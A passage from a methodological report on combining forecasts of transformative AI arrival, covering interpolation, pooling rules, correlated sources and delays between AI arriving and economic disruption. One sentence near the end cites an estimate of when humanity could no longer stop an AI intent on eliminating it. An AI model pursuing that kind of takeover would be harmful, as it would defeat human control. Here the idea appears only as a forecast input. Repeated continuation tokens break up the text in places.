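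Finding the value for the right year usually means interpolating, since most sources publish only a few points of their distribution. Between points at years a and b, the simplest method is a straight line:

F(t) = F(a) + [(t − a)/(b − a)] × [F(b) − F(a)]

LEAP's figures were about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. A straight line between them gives 31% for 2045, and a constant hazard rate gives 32%. The choice matters more when the points are far apart. In 2022, Cotra revised her probabilities to 60% by 2050 and 97% by 2100. For 2070, the straight line gives 75% and a constant hazard gives 86%. The straight line implies that the yearly hazard climbs from about 2% in 2051 to about 20% in 2100. Without a reason to expect that climb, the constant hazard is the better assumption.

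A forecast gives little basis for estimating probabilities after its last published point. Metaculus users give a 75% probability that general AI will exist by October 2036. If the hazard rate after that date stays the same as it was between their median and that date, the probability by the end of 2045 is 91%. If the remaining 25% represents worlds in which general AI never arrives, the probability by the end of 2045 is still 75%.

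A curve fitted to a forecaster's published points can still misstate the forecast. In 2021, Karnofsky forecast a more than 10% chance of TAI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve, the family that AI Impacts uses for its respondents, to the last two figures and ignored the 10%. The resulting curve passes 10% in 2024 and reaches 24% by 2030, which puts TAI much earlier than his three figures suggest. Epoch AI warns that the curve probably misses important parts of his view.

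Pooling probabilities for the target year is also safer than pooling whole curves. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* fits curves to forecasts from AI experts, Bio Anchors and Davidson's model of failed attempts. Two families of curve both give 25%, 18% and 8% for 2036, but the aggregate for that year is 8% with one family and 18% with the other, so the difference must come from how the curves were combined.

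Averaging hazard rates also gives the wrong probability. Two models with constant hazards of 10% and 0.1% a year imply probabilities of 88% and 2% that TAI arrives within 20 years, which average to 45%. Averaging the hazards first gives 5.05% a year and a probability of 65%.

### Removing years that have passed

An old forecast needs the correction for non-arrival given at the beginning. If it gave TAI a 10% chance by 2025 and 50% by 2040, its probability for 2040 is now:

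(0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.44

The correction is largest for dates close to the present. When Samotsvety (2023) updated its forecast of AGI, its members' average probabilities were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their average date for a 10% chance of AGI was 2026. If 2026 ends without AGI, the three probabilities become 23%, 59% and 79%.

This calculation accounts only for the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. It ignores everything else that has happened since January 2023, most of which has led forecasters to expect AGI sooner. Samotsvety's members would therefore not give 23% today, and a newer forecast from them would be far better than a corrected old one.

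The correction also requires agreement that the event hasn't happened. In October 2026, Metaculus users' forecasts implied a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived by 23 September and a 50% chance that it would arrive by September 2027. If they had forgotten to update, the second figure should fall to (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or 33%. But if they thought that an existing system might already qualify, the 25% reflects that belief and shouldn't be removed.

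A forecaster who uses several models should also update their weights as years pass without TAI. Suppose she trusted two models equally a few years ago. The fast model gave TAI a 40% chance by 2026 and 90% by 2040, and the slow one gave 2% and 20%. After 2026 passes without TAI, the corrected figures for 2040 are 83% and 18%, and their plain average is 51%. But the slow model should now get more weight, because it gave a much higher probability to TAI not arriving by 2026. Each weight should be multiplied by that probability, which is 0.6 for the fast model and 0.98 for the slow one. After rescaling, the weights are 38% and 62%, and p is 43%. She would get the same answer by averaging the original curves and then correcting the average for the years that have passed.

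### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Suppose a forecaster has three estimates for the same year: 5% from a model based on failed attempts, 20% from an expert panel and 60% from a question platform. If she trusts them equally, she can use their arithmetic mean, which is about 28%.

The main alternative is to average odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, o = p/(1 − p), so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of the odds is:

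o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the pooled probability is o/(1 + o)

Here the odds are 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0197, its cube root is 0.27, and the pooled probability is 0.27/1.27, or 21%. The running example uses P(D) = 0.1 + 0.4p, so its forecast for P(D) is 21% with the arithmetic mean and 19% with pooled odds.

The two rules differ much more when an estimate is close to zero. Replacing the 5% with smaller numbers gives:

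| Lowest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 7% |
| 0.0001% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 27% | 0 |

People who prefer to pool odds object that the arithmetic mean of probabilities treats "one in a million" and "one in a thousand" almost identically, even though a person who gives the first estimate is claiming to have far stronger evidence. If that person is a careful insider who knows that a project has been cancelled, the pooled estimate should fall noticeably.

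The last column is less convincing to someone who doubts the extreme source. A single answer of 0 can override everyone else's estimates. Experts also often arrive at tiny probabilities by reporting the result of a calculation without allowing for the chance that the calculation is wrong. The second problem is more relevant to TAI, because it is hard to see what evidence could justify a probability of one in a million for a date decades away.

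*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives several other arguments for the arithmetic mean. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as taking their geometric mean.) One is that probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes have to add up to 100%. Its example has three experts and three outcomes, and can be restated with arrival dates:

| | Before 2035 | 2035 to 2050 | Later or never |
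|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Arithmetic mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

The last row adds up to 97.4%. Rescaling it to 100% would correct the total, but the probability of arrival before 2035 would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the later periods. Pooling the cumulative probabilities F(t) gives a proper distribution, but the values differ slightly, and the middle period gets 35%. Discrepancies of this size are acceptable in a disruption forecast for one year.

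If one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which, the probability of TAI is the weighted arithmetic mean of the models' probabilities, with each model weighted by the chance that it is right. No other rule gives the correct answer. The mean also suits decisions, because the expected value of a bet on an event is proportional to the event's probability.

One reader replied with the example of a lottery. If nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which makes a ticket look well worth buying. One bad estimate can therefore badly distort the result under either rule. The mean is vulnerable to a high estimate of something very unlikely, and pooled odds are vulnerable to an estimate near zero or one. The median is less sensitive to both kinds of error, but it ignores how far apart the other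 estimates are.

The best argument for pooling odds is that it has been more accurate in tests. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) pooled the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than either the arithmetic mean or the median. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with recent forecasts given more weight, the average squared error was 0.116 for pooled odds and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. With all forecasts weighted equally, the errors were 0.130 and 0.138. Favouring recent forecasts helped about twice as much as switching to odds, which is another reason to discount old timelines.

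Pooling odds also has a theoretical advantage over taking the arithmetic mean. If all the forecasters agree on how strong a new piece of evidence is, they get the same result whether they update on it before or after pooling.

These arguments support different rules for different inputs. The arithmetic mean is right for estimates from models that start from incompatible assumptions, since at most one set of assumptions can hold. Pooling the odds is a reasonable default for estimates from people who have already considered everything they know, provided none of them gives an absurdly extreme answer. When all the estimates lie between 10% and 90%, the two rules usually agree to within about three percentage points, so the choice matters little.

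### Pushing the result towards 0 or 1

Any average lies between the lowest and highest estimates, but sometimes the right answer lies outside that range. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who both start at 50% on a claim, then collect independent evidence against it and each end at 25%. Each expert's evidence moves the odds from 1:1 to 1:3, so someone who knows both pieces of evidence should put the odds at 1:9, a probability of 10%.

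Forecasters "extremise" a pooled estimate by raising its odds to a power greater than 1, which moves the probability further from 50%. On Metaculus questions, a power of 1.55 reduced the squared error of pooled odds from 0.116 to 0.111. However, that power was chosen after the outcomes were known, and part of the gain came from years in which the site's users were underconfident.

Extremising is justified when the forecasters hold different evidence, or when their pooled forecasts have a record of being too cautious. It also needs the right starting point. If two experts both started at 10% and moved up to 25% on different evidence, their combined evidence would imply 50%. Simply raising the odds to a power greater than one would instead push the forecast below 25%, because that method moves probabilities away from 50%.

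For TAI, the assumed starting point determines whether the adjustment raises or lowers the estimate. Raising the pooled odds of 0.27 from the earlier example to the power of 1.55, which treats 50% as the starting point, lowers the estimate from 21% to 12%. If the three sources had instead started from a common 10% and moved up, the same adjustment measured from 10% would raise it from 21% to 31%. Nobody knows what the common starting point was. Most of these forecasters have also read the same reports and tried the same AI systems, so they have little independent evidence to combine. For both reasons, a forecaster should leave the pooled figure unadjusted.

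### Epoch AI's review of 2023

Epoch AI's literature review, released in early 2023, is the most thorough published attempt to combine timelines. It is too old to give a current value of p, but it shows how the whole procedure works.

Epoch AI separated models from judgments. This report hasn't yet described three of Epoch's five models. The insights-based model estimates what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and assumes that the rest will come at the steady rate seen since 1945. The phase-transitions model treats farming and industry as earlier jumps in economic growth, and estimates how many times the economy will double before the next jump. The whole-brain-emulation model forecasts when people could scan a human brain and run a detailed copy of it on a computer.

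Eight staff members then weighted each model by how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and each judgment by how well calibrated its source was likely to be.

| Source | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 0.50 |
| Davidson's model of failed attempts | 6% | 11% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | 0.16 |
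| Insights-based | 4% | 8% | 15% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 0.03 |
| **Models, pooled** | 8% | 27% | 54% | |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 0.23 |
| Cotra (2022) | 15% | 60% | 97% | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | 12% | 40% | 74% | 0.08 |
| **Judgments, pooled** | 25% | 57% | 88% | |

Epoch AI combined the models' estimates using a weighted arithmetic mean, because each model starts from different assumptions. It combined the judgment-based estimates using a weighted geometric mean of odds, because the people who made them had tried to take everything into account.

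The pooled 8% for 2030 can't be an average of the models' published figures, since 8% is the highest of them. Weighting the published figures directly gives 6% for 2030, 29% for 2050 and 51% for 2100. The difference presumably comes from the gamma curves that Epoch AI fitted to every source before pooling, which don't pass exactly through the published points.

The same effect is clearer in Samotsvety's row. The group's own arithmetic means were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, and its geometric means of odds were 30%, 63% and 82%. The two rules gave similar results because the members agreed with each other. Epoch AI then fitted a gamma curve to each member's forecasts and pooled the curves' odds, which gave 28%, about 60% and 89% for the same years. Switching the pooling rule changed no figure by more than one point, while fitting the curves raised the 2100 figure by seven. The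 probability reaches 90% in 2164 on average in the members' own answers, but in 2104 in the fitted version. This is a reason to be suspicious of probabilities for the distant future that come from the tails of fitted curves.

The weights matter even more. One member of staff gave Bio Anchors 0.83 and Davidson's model 0.08, while another gave them 0.14 and 0.43. Applied to the models' published figures for 2050, the first set of weights gives about 41% and the second 16%. In the running example, P(D) is then 26% or 16%, respectively. The two colleagues had read the same reports, and their disagreement isn't visible in the published average of 0.50.

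The probability of transformative AI by 2050 depends more on the weights than on the pooling rule. With the average weights, pooling the models' odds gives 24% instead of 29%, a much smaller change than switching from one staff member's weights to the other's. Epoch AI says that the pooled timelines are even more sensitive to the pooling rule than to the weights. That may well be true of the median date, because the models' pooled curve is so flat that a change of five percentage points can move the date by about nine years.

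Taking the arithmetic mean also treats the models as competing estimates of the same probability, but a reader of Epoch's post about the review pointed out that brain emulation is a separate route to TAI. If Bio Anchors is right that machine learning has a 47% chance of producing TAI by 2050, and emulation has an independent 25% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.53 × 0.75 = 60%, while their average is 36%. The two routes aren't fully independent, because both need cheap computing power. One of the review's authors also replied that many of the other models implicitly allow for emulation. But a model of a single route gives a minimum for p, so averaging it with a forecast that covers every route will usually make p too low.

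Epoch AI pooled the model-based and judgment-based forecasts separately and never combined the two results. The median is 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. Epoch AI regards the models as material for a starting estimate and the judgments as what people believe after considering such material. On that view, averaging the models' 27% for 2050 with the judgments' 57% would count the models twice, so the judgments should be used alone. A forecaster who thinks recent progress influenced the judges too much could still give the models some separate weight, but she should say so.

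### Sources that repeat one another

Several of the judgments in Epoch AI's table depend on models in the same table. Cotra's forecast came from Bio Anchors with revised inputs, Karnofsky drew on several of the models, and Metaculus users could have read all of them. Agreement among five judgments is much weaker evidence if they all started from the same report.

Suppose one model gives TAI a 50% chance, two commentators repeat that figure, and an unrelated source gives 10%. The average of the four publications is 40%, but the average of the two original estimates is 30%. Before choosing weights, a forecaster should trace each number to its origin, then split each original estimate's weight among the publications that report it.

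People usually adjust the estimates they borrow, so their errors are only partly shared. If n sources are equally reliable and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources. With a correlation of 0.6, five sources are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI timelines, but the formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the benefit of adding sources.

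It is sensible for forecasters who want to be right to defer to other experts, but doing so makes them less useful as sources. In the discussion of *Broad timelines*, one commenter gives probabilities close to his or her own view before deferring, to avoid "deference cascades". The commenter gives about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. Someone collecting estimates should prefer those made before deferring and do the pooling herself.

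Investment is an even less independent signal. Sarma and colleagues observe that the companies spending the most on AI also tend to make the boldest forecasts, and that the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other. These companies may also be spending out of fear that a competitor will build transformative AI first. If a pool includes a chief executive's prediction, forecasters shouldn't count the company's data centres as separate evidence.

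### Whether to use one number at all

Sarma and colleagues doubt that forecasts should be averaged. They suggest that decision-makers learn the views of technological change behind the numbers, and they sort experts into three groups. Scaling maximalists expect more computing power and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates think existing methods need significant new ideas, which could take until the 2050s or later. Economic skeptics may accept either date but expect slow adoption to delay economic transformation until the 2040s or later.

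Planners would test their policies against each of these views and set triggers for changing course, such as AI that completes several-week software projects without help. Sarma and colleagues also complain that officials can't tell from a bare "20%" whether anything they do would change it. They would prefer forecasts conditional on different policies.

This is good advice for designing a response, because people plan better when they have imagined the event in detail. The grouping also helps check a pool of estimates. An economic skeptic's date for transformation belongs in P(D | TAI), and averaging it with other people's dates for the technology would count slow adoption as a delay in the technology itself.

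Scenarios alone don't determine how much to spend on each. A foundation might have to choose between a project that does one unit of good whenever TAI arrives and a slower project that does two units, but only if TAI takes more than ten years. The slower project is better in expectation if 2(1 − p) is greater than 1, where p is the probability of TAI within ten years. If the foundation funds the slower project, it is acting as though p were below 50%, even if its staff have only discussed scenarios. If the staff write down their estimate of p, other people can at least challenge it.

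Ord objects to compressing a distribution into one date. His own median for TAI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He also examines an earlier distribution of Kokotajlo's, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Planning only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord's piece, published by Forethought, argues for "broad timelines" and for hedging against early arrival without giving up on work that takes years to pay off.

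People who agree on a broad distribution can still disagree about how to allocate effort. The commenter with the short timelines agreed with much of Ord's case, but thought that most people should focus on early arrival because fewer people are working on the problem now and early arrival is riskier. This amounts to weighting each probability by the value of work aimed at that period. If work aimed at the current term were three times as valuable as work aimed at the distant future, and work aimed at the next term twice as valuable, Kokotajlo's probabilities of 28%, 35%, 13% and 24% would become effort shares of 44%, 37%, 7% and 13%. These multipliers are invented, and dividing effort in proportion is only a rule of thumb.

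Ord himself uses a single probability when the question allows it. After publishing *The Precipice*, he thought there might not be time for another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives TAI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The rest of his distribution doesn't affect this calculation, which depends only on whether the book has its effect before TAI arrives.

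A disruption forecast with one yes-or-no term for TAI needs only the mean of the estimates of p, as long as the probabilities of disruption with and without TAI are the same for every estimate. If a forecaster uses P(D) = 0.1 + 0.4p and thinks p is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, P(D) is either 14% or 30%, which averages to 22%. She gets the same answer by putting the mean, 30%, into the formula, because P(D) is a straight line in p. If the models with early dates also imply a more violent disruption, she should calculate P(D) separately for each model and average the results.

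When the harm depends on when TAI arrives, a forecast of that harm needs the probability of arrival by each year, not just by one year. The steady and late forecasters described earlier both gave TAI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. But for an insurer that loses a fixed sum every year after TAI arrives, the steady forecast implies an average of 3.9 years of losses by then, while the late one implies only about 2.1.

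The spread of the estimates also matters to anyone who can wait. A p of 30% gives the same P(D) today whether it comes from five sources near 30% or from sources split between 5% and 55%. But in the second case, evidence about which sources are right could change the forecast a lot, so it is worth gathering that evidence or choosing a plan that is easy to reverse.

Ord dislikes publishing single dates because most readers take a median as a deadline and will dismiss the forecaster when it passes without transformative AI. Another participant in the discussion suggests giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, as American universities do for their applicants' test scores. A disruption forecast can similarly report the p it used, the year it refers to, and the values of P(D) at the lowest and highest estimates in the pool. With the earlier example's estimates of 5%, 20% and 60%, P(D) would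 be 21%, with a range from 12% to 34%.

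## Combining the number with the probabilities of other events

Few disruption forecasts depend on TAI alone. An economist who forecasts mass unemployment by 2040 must also account for wars, pandemics and depressions, and will probably take those probabilities from other people. Multiplying and adding these probabilities gives the right answer only under conditions that people rarely check.

### Conditions that a forecast already carries

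AI Impacts asks researchers when HLMI will be feasible if science continues without major disruption. Their 50% for 2042 is therefore a conditional probability, and it leaves out futures in which a world war closes the laboratories. A forecaster who wants an unconditional figure has to put those futures back. If N means that nothing seriously disrupts science before the target year, then:

P(TAI) = P(TAI | N)·P(N) + P(TAI | not N)·(1 − P(N))

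Suppose she uses the researchers' 50% as the chance of TAI if no disaster seriously disrupts science before 2042. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a war or some other disaster does, and gives TAI a 25% chance if that happens. Her p is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 45%.

If she prefers a single multiplication, she needs to multiply 50% by the chance that no disruption delays TAI past 2042 in a world otherwise on course to have it by then. In her example that chance is 90%. Multiplying by 0.8, the chance of no serious disruption, gives 40%, which would be right only if any serious disruption made TAI by 2042 impossible. A huge war in 2028 might do so, but a war in 2041 would probably come too late to stop TAI that was otherwise going to arrive by 2042.

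Some forecasts already account for the risk of war. Metaculus users, for example, predict when developers will announce general AI, allowing for everything else that might happen. If a forecaster multiplies a 45% forecast of this kind by 0.8, the chance of no war, she gets 36% and has counted the risk of war twice.

The AI Futures Project forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, on the condition that AI progresses about as fast as is technically feasible and nobody deliberately slows it much. Suppose "probably" means 60%. Someone who thinks a serious slowdown has a 25% chance of happening, and that arrival in 2027 would then have a 20% chance, gets an overall probability of arrival in 2027 of 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 50%. The "before 2100" in LEAP's question about AGI is a similar condition.

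The condition causes the largest error when it excludes the event being forecast. Suppose D is a war between great powers by 2042. The researchers' 50% applies to worlds in which science is undisrupted, and few of those contain such a war. Using 50% as p in the two-branch formula would assume that TAI is just as likely in worlds where the war came first.

It can be hard to tell whether a forecast really assumes undisrupted science. AI Impacts tells researchers to assume it, but a researcher may give her ordinary forecast anyway. A Metaculus user is free to consider a war but may never think of one. When the assumption is unclear from the wording, the forecaster can calculate p both with and without it. Here the two answers are 45% and 50%, which changes P(D) in the running example by two percentage points. The survey's question format has a much larger effect, so this error is worth correcting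 but doesn't deserve much time.

### Wars that delay AI, and AI that leads to war

A war can affect when TAI arrives, and TAI, or the prospect of it, may also cause a war. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at a drug company, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, describe both effects in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*.

In 2019, factories in Taiwan made 92% of the world's most advanced chips. The chairman of TSMC, the island's main chipmaker, has said that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore expect even a quick and bloodless invasion to delay advanced AI by years. Progress in AI could also make an invasion more likely, because a government that sees a rival about to automate its economy may fear for its own exports and army and conclude that it has little time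 to act.

Events that affect each other are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives the wrong chance of both. The correct rule is:

P(TAI and war) = P(TAI)·P(war | TAI)

Seven forecasters at Samotsvety, whose calculations treat 2024 as the current year, estimated the chance that various catastrophes would directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. In a comment, one of them based the estimate for war on the chance of superintelligence within ten years, which the forecaster put at about 40%. The forecaster put the chance of such a war at perhaps 60% if superintelligence arrived, because of the instability it would bring, and about 25% if it didn't. The total chance is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 39%.

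| | War | No war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 24% | 16% | 40% |
| No superintelligence | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| Total | 39% | 61% | 100% |

Someone who saw only the total probabilities and assumed the events were independent would put the chance of both at 0.4 × 0.39 = 16% instead of 24%. A government using that estimate would be planning for a combination about 50% more likely than it thought.

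The 39% chance of war also assumes a timeline for superintelligence. If the probability of superintelligence within the decade is p, this forecaster's chance of war is 0.25 + 0.35p. A reader who accepts the rest of the reasoning but thinks superintelligence is only 10% likely in that period should use 28.5% for war. If she combines the 39% with her own 10%, her forecast will rely on two different timelines.

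The conditional probabilities are harder to choose than they look, because TAI's arrival is evidence about the past as well as the future. It suggests that no early war wrecked the chip supply. The safest way to handle this is to put the events in chronological order. In a simplified example, the period lasts ten years and TAI can arrive only at the midpoint. The chance of an early war is 15%. The chance that TAI then arrives is 40% if there has been no war and 10% if there has. If there was no early war, the chance of a late one is 30% with TAI and 10% without it.

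| Sequence | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Early war, then TAI | 0.15 × 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Early war, no TAI | 0.15 × 0.9 | 13.5% |
| TAI, then war | 0.85 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 10.2% |
| TAI, no war | 0.85 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 23.8% |
| No TAI, late war | 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 5.1% |
| Neither | 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 45.9% |

TAI arrives in 35.5% of cases and war occurs in 30.3%. Both occur in 11.7%, close to the 10.8% expected if they were independent. Each event strongly affects the other, but the two effects largely cancel. With other numbers they wouldn't, and a forecaster can't tell whether they do without writing out the sequences.

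Progress towards AGI would also increase some dangers and reduce others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect it to make natural pandemics less dangerous, because it would bring better medicine, and engineered pandemics more likely, because the same tools would help people design pathogens. A single figure for all pandemics would hide these opposite effects.

### Categories that overlap

It is tempting to add up a list of dangers to get the chance that at least one occurs. These are the larger entries in the Samotsvety list:

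| Cause of more than a million deaths in a year, within ten years | Probability |
|---|---|
| War | 23% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% |
| Something not on the list | 21% |
| A third world war | 12% |
| AI | 10% |
| Climate change | 2.5% |
| Accidental biological or chemical disaster | 2.4% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% |

(The group's more detailed discussion gives 25% for war and 15% for a world war, apparently because it leaves out one forecaster whom the list includes.)

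With the smaller entries, such as volcanoes at 1%, the list adds up to 98%. This sum is the expected *number* of categories that will have an entry, and nobody in the group thinks that a catastrophe is 98% likely. One event can count in several categories. For example, if a country used an AI-designed biological weapon in a third world war, the group would count it under AI, biological weapons and both kinds of war.

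The usual way to combine two dangers with probabilities a and b is to multiply the chances of escaping each:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

This calculation requires the events to be independent. Applying it to the whole list gives 66%. Removing the separate entry for world war, which "war" already includes, lowers the result to 61%, but that figure is still calculated as if war and AI were unrelated.

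How much this matters for war and AI depends on how far they overlap. A comment on the AI entry uses the same 40% for superintelligence, and gives a 70% chance of a million deaths due to AI if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't, counting AI-powered wars. That makes 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%. Combined with the 39% for war, the chance of at least one is:

- 79% if the two never happen together
- 63% if they are independent
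- 59% if they are independent once it is known whether superintelligence exists
- 40% if every such war is also an AI catastrophe

The remedy is to make the categories mutually exclusive before adding their probabilities. A forecaster could use "war, whatever its cause" and "deaths due to AI outside war". If she thinks that 25 of the 40 percentage points for AI come from wars, the second category has a probability of 15%. She should also subtract the probability that AI kills a million people outside a war and a war kills a million as well. If she considers that probability negligible, the total is 39% + 15% = 54%.

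The same problem arises in the two-branch formula. P(D | TAI) has to cover disruption from every cause in a world with TAI, including an ordinary recession. Adding a separate term for recessions therefore counts some of them twice.

A borrowed probability must also use a threshold that fits the forecast. Samotsvety gives a 0.59% chance of a financial crisis that directly kills over a million people in a year. One member put the chance of a crisis happening at all at 15%. A forecaster of unemployment needs a figure like the 15%, and if she used the 0.59% from the summary, her probability of a crisis would be about 25 times too low.

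### When beliefs about AI come in packages

The next error can occur even if every panelist reasons perfectly. Suppose half the panel give TAI by 2040 a probability of 0.8, and a collapse in office employment a probability of 0.6 if TAI exists. The other half give 0.2 and 0.1. The first group's probability of both TAI and a collapse is 0.48, and the second group's is 0.02, so the panel's average is 0.25.

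A reader who has only the panel's average answers would multiply 0.5 by 0.35 and get 0.175. She has lost almost a third of the probability, because the people who think TAI likely are the same people who think it disruptive. In general:

average of p × q = (average p × average q) + covariance of p and q

Here q is each person's P(D | TAI). The first group is 0.3 above the average p and 0.25 above the average q, and the second group is below both averages by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, which is the missing amount.

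Beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive and how disruptive it will be are plausibly correlated. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development has reason to expect both an early date and severe disruption, while a forecaster who expects slow, uneven progress may also expect society to have time to adjust.

Careless definitions can produce the reverse pattern. A panelist who thinks that AGI already exists probably has a fairly ordinary product in mind, and will give it a small effect. If half the panel gave 0.8 and 0.1 and the other half gave 0.2 and 0.6, the averages would be the same as before, but the average product would be only 0.10. The published averages of 0.5 and 0.35 are therefore compatible with average products of 0.10, 0.175 and 0.25, and we can't tell from them which is correct.

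As with models that disagree, the solution is to calculate P(D) separately for each member and average the results. A forecaster who takes p from a survey of AI researchers and the effect from a survey of economists can't do this, because no one answered both. She can still calculate how much a plausible correlation between the two answers, positive or negative, would change her result.

One person can make the same mistake when a single unknown affects two inputs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoided it when they estimated the probability that industry could supply enough chips and enough electricity for AGI by 2043. They didn't know how much computing AGI would need, so they considered seven equally likely levels, from fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which factories cut chips) to more than a billion. Averaged across the levels, the chance of having enough wafers was 51% and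 the chance of having enough power was 57%. Multiplying these averages gives 29%, which is too low because both are easy to supply if AGI needs little computing and nearly impossible to supply if it needs a vast amount. They instead multiplied the two chances within each level and then averaged the results, which gave 46%.

### The delay between existence and disruption

The value of p says when TAI will exist, and most disruptions will come later. If f(s) is the probability that TAI arrives in year s, and G(d) is the probability that the disruption follows within d years, then:

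P(D by year T) = Σ f(s) × G(T − s)

The sum runs over every year s up to T. It leaves out disruption from other causes, which the forecaster adds separately.

Scott Alexander gives both inputs in *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His "diffusion gap" is the time from AGI until AI actually does half of knowledge work. He gives the gap a 25% chance of being under three years and a 50% chance of being under ten.

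To estimate the median gap, he starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread after it became invaluable for most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, and it could do the work of the IT department that a company would otherwise have to hire to introduce it. His main reason for expecting a long gap is regulation, though he notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

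To apply the formula, someone has to fill in the years between his figures. The simplest choices are these:

- The first 25% arrives at the end of 2027.
- The next 25% is spread evenly over 2028 to 2034, or 3.6% a year, and the 25% after that over 2035 to 2045, or 2.3% a year. Each year's share arrives at the end of the year.
- G rises in a straight line from zero to 25% over the first three years, and from 25% to 50% over the next seven.
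- The gap is equally long whenever AGI arrives.

For the end of 2030, AGI that arrived in 2027 has had three years to spread, AGI from 2028 has had two, and AGI from 2029 has had one:

0.25 × 0.25 + 0.036 × 0.167 + 0.036 × 0.083 = 7%

The same calculation for later years gives:

| By the end of | AGI exists | AI does half of knowledge work | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 36% | 7% | 20% |
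| 2035 | 52% | 17% | 33% |
| 2037 | 57% | 22% | 39% |

The last column is P(D | TAI) for this disruption, assuming AI can do half of knowledge work only after AGI exists. It nearly doubles in seven years solely because the disruption has more time to occur. A forecaster who uses one value of P(D | TAI) for every year will therefore overestimate it for early years, underestimate it for late ones, or both.

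The table stops at 2037 because Alexander gives no figure for gaps longer than ten years, by which time he thinks other changes will have made "diffusion" a meaningless idea. Adding the two medians, 2034 and ten years, gives 2044, which is probably too early as a median date for the disruption. His figures put the probability of disruption by the end of 2044 between 31% and 54%, depending on what happens after the tenth year.

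Using other shapes for the gap's first three years makes little difference, giving between 6% and 9% for 2030. The assumption that the gap is the same length for early and late AGI matters more, because correlated beliefs can distort a sum over years just as they distort a product. If AGI comes by 2027 because AI is rapidly improving itself, it may also be unusually good at spreading itself. Suppose the chance of a gap under three years is 50% for arrivals by 2027 and 17% for later ones, which keeps the overall figure at 25%. The probability for 2030 then rises from 7% to 13%.

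Alexander also expects AI to surpass the top human geniuses in most fields a median of four years after AGI, well before the end of the ten years he allows for diffusion. If he is right, the AI that does half of knowledge work will usually be far more capable than the first AI that was able to do it. A long gap between capability and use would then be a reason to expect disruption later, but not to expect it to be milder.

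Other disruptions need their own estimates of the gap. For a cyberattack, which hardly depends on deployment, G may be close to its final value within months. Alexander separately estimates how long after AGI humanity would lose any plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate it. He gives that gap the same 25% chance of being under three years and 50% chance of being under ten, so the table's figures also apply to that event. They are the probabilities that humanity would be unable to stop such an AI, whether or not any AI would try.

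### Ten steps to 0.4%

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% probability of TAI by 2043, using a single calculation that included the chances of wars, pandemics and depressions. They made the estimate for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, including the cost of robot bodies, and that is already deployed at scale. It lists ten things that must happen by 2043. The probability given for each assumes that the earlier ones on the list have happened.

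| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
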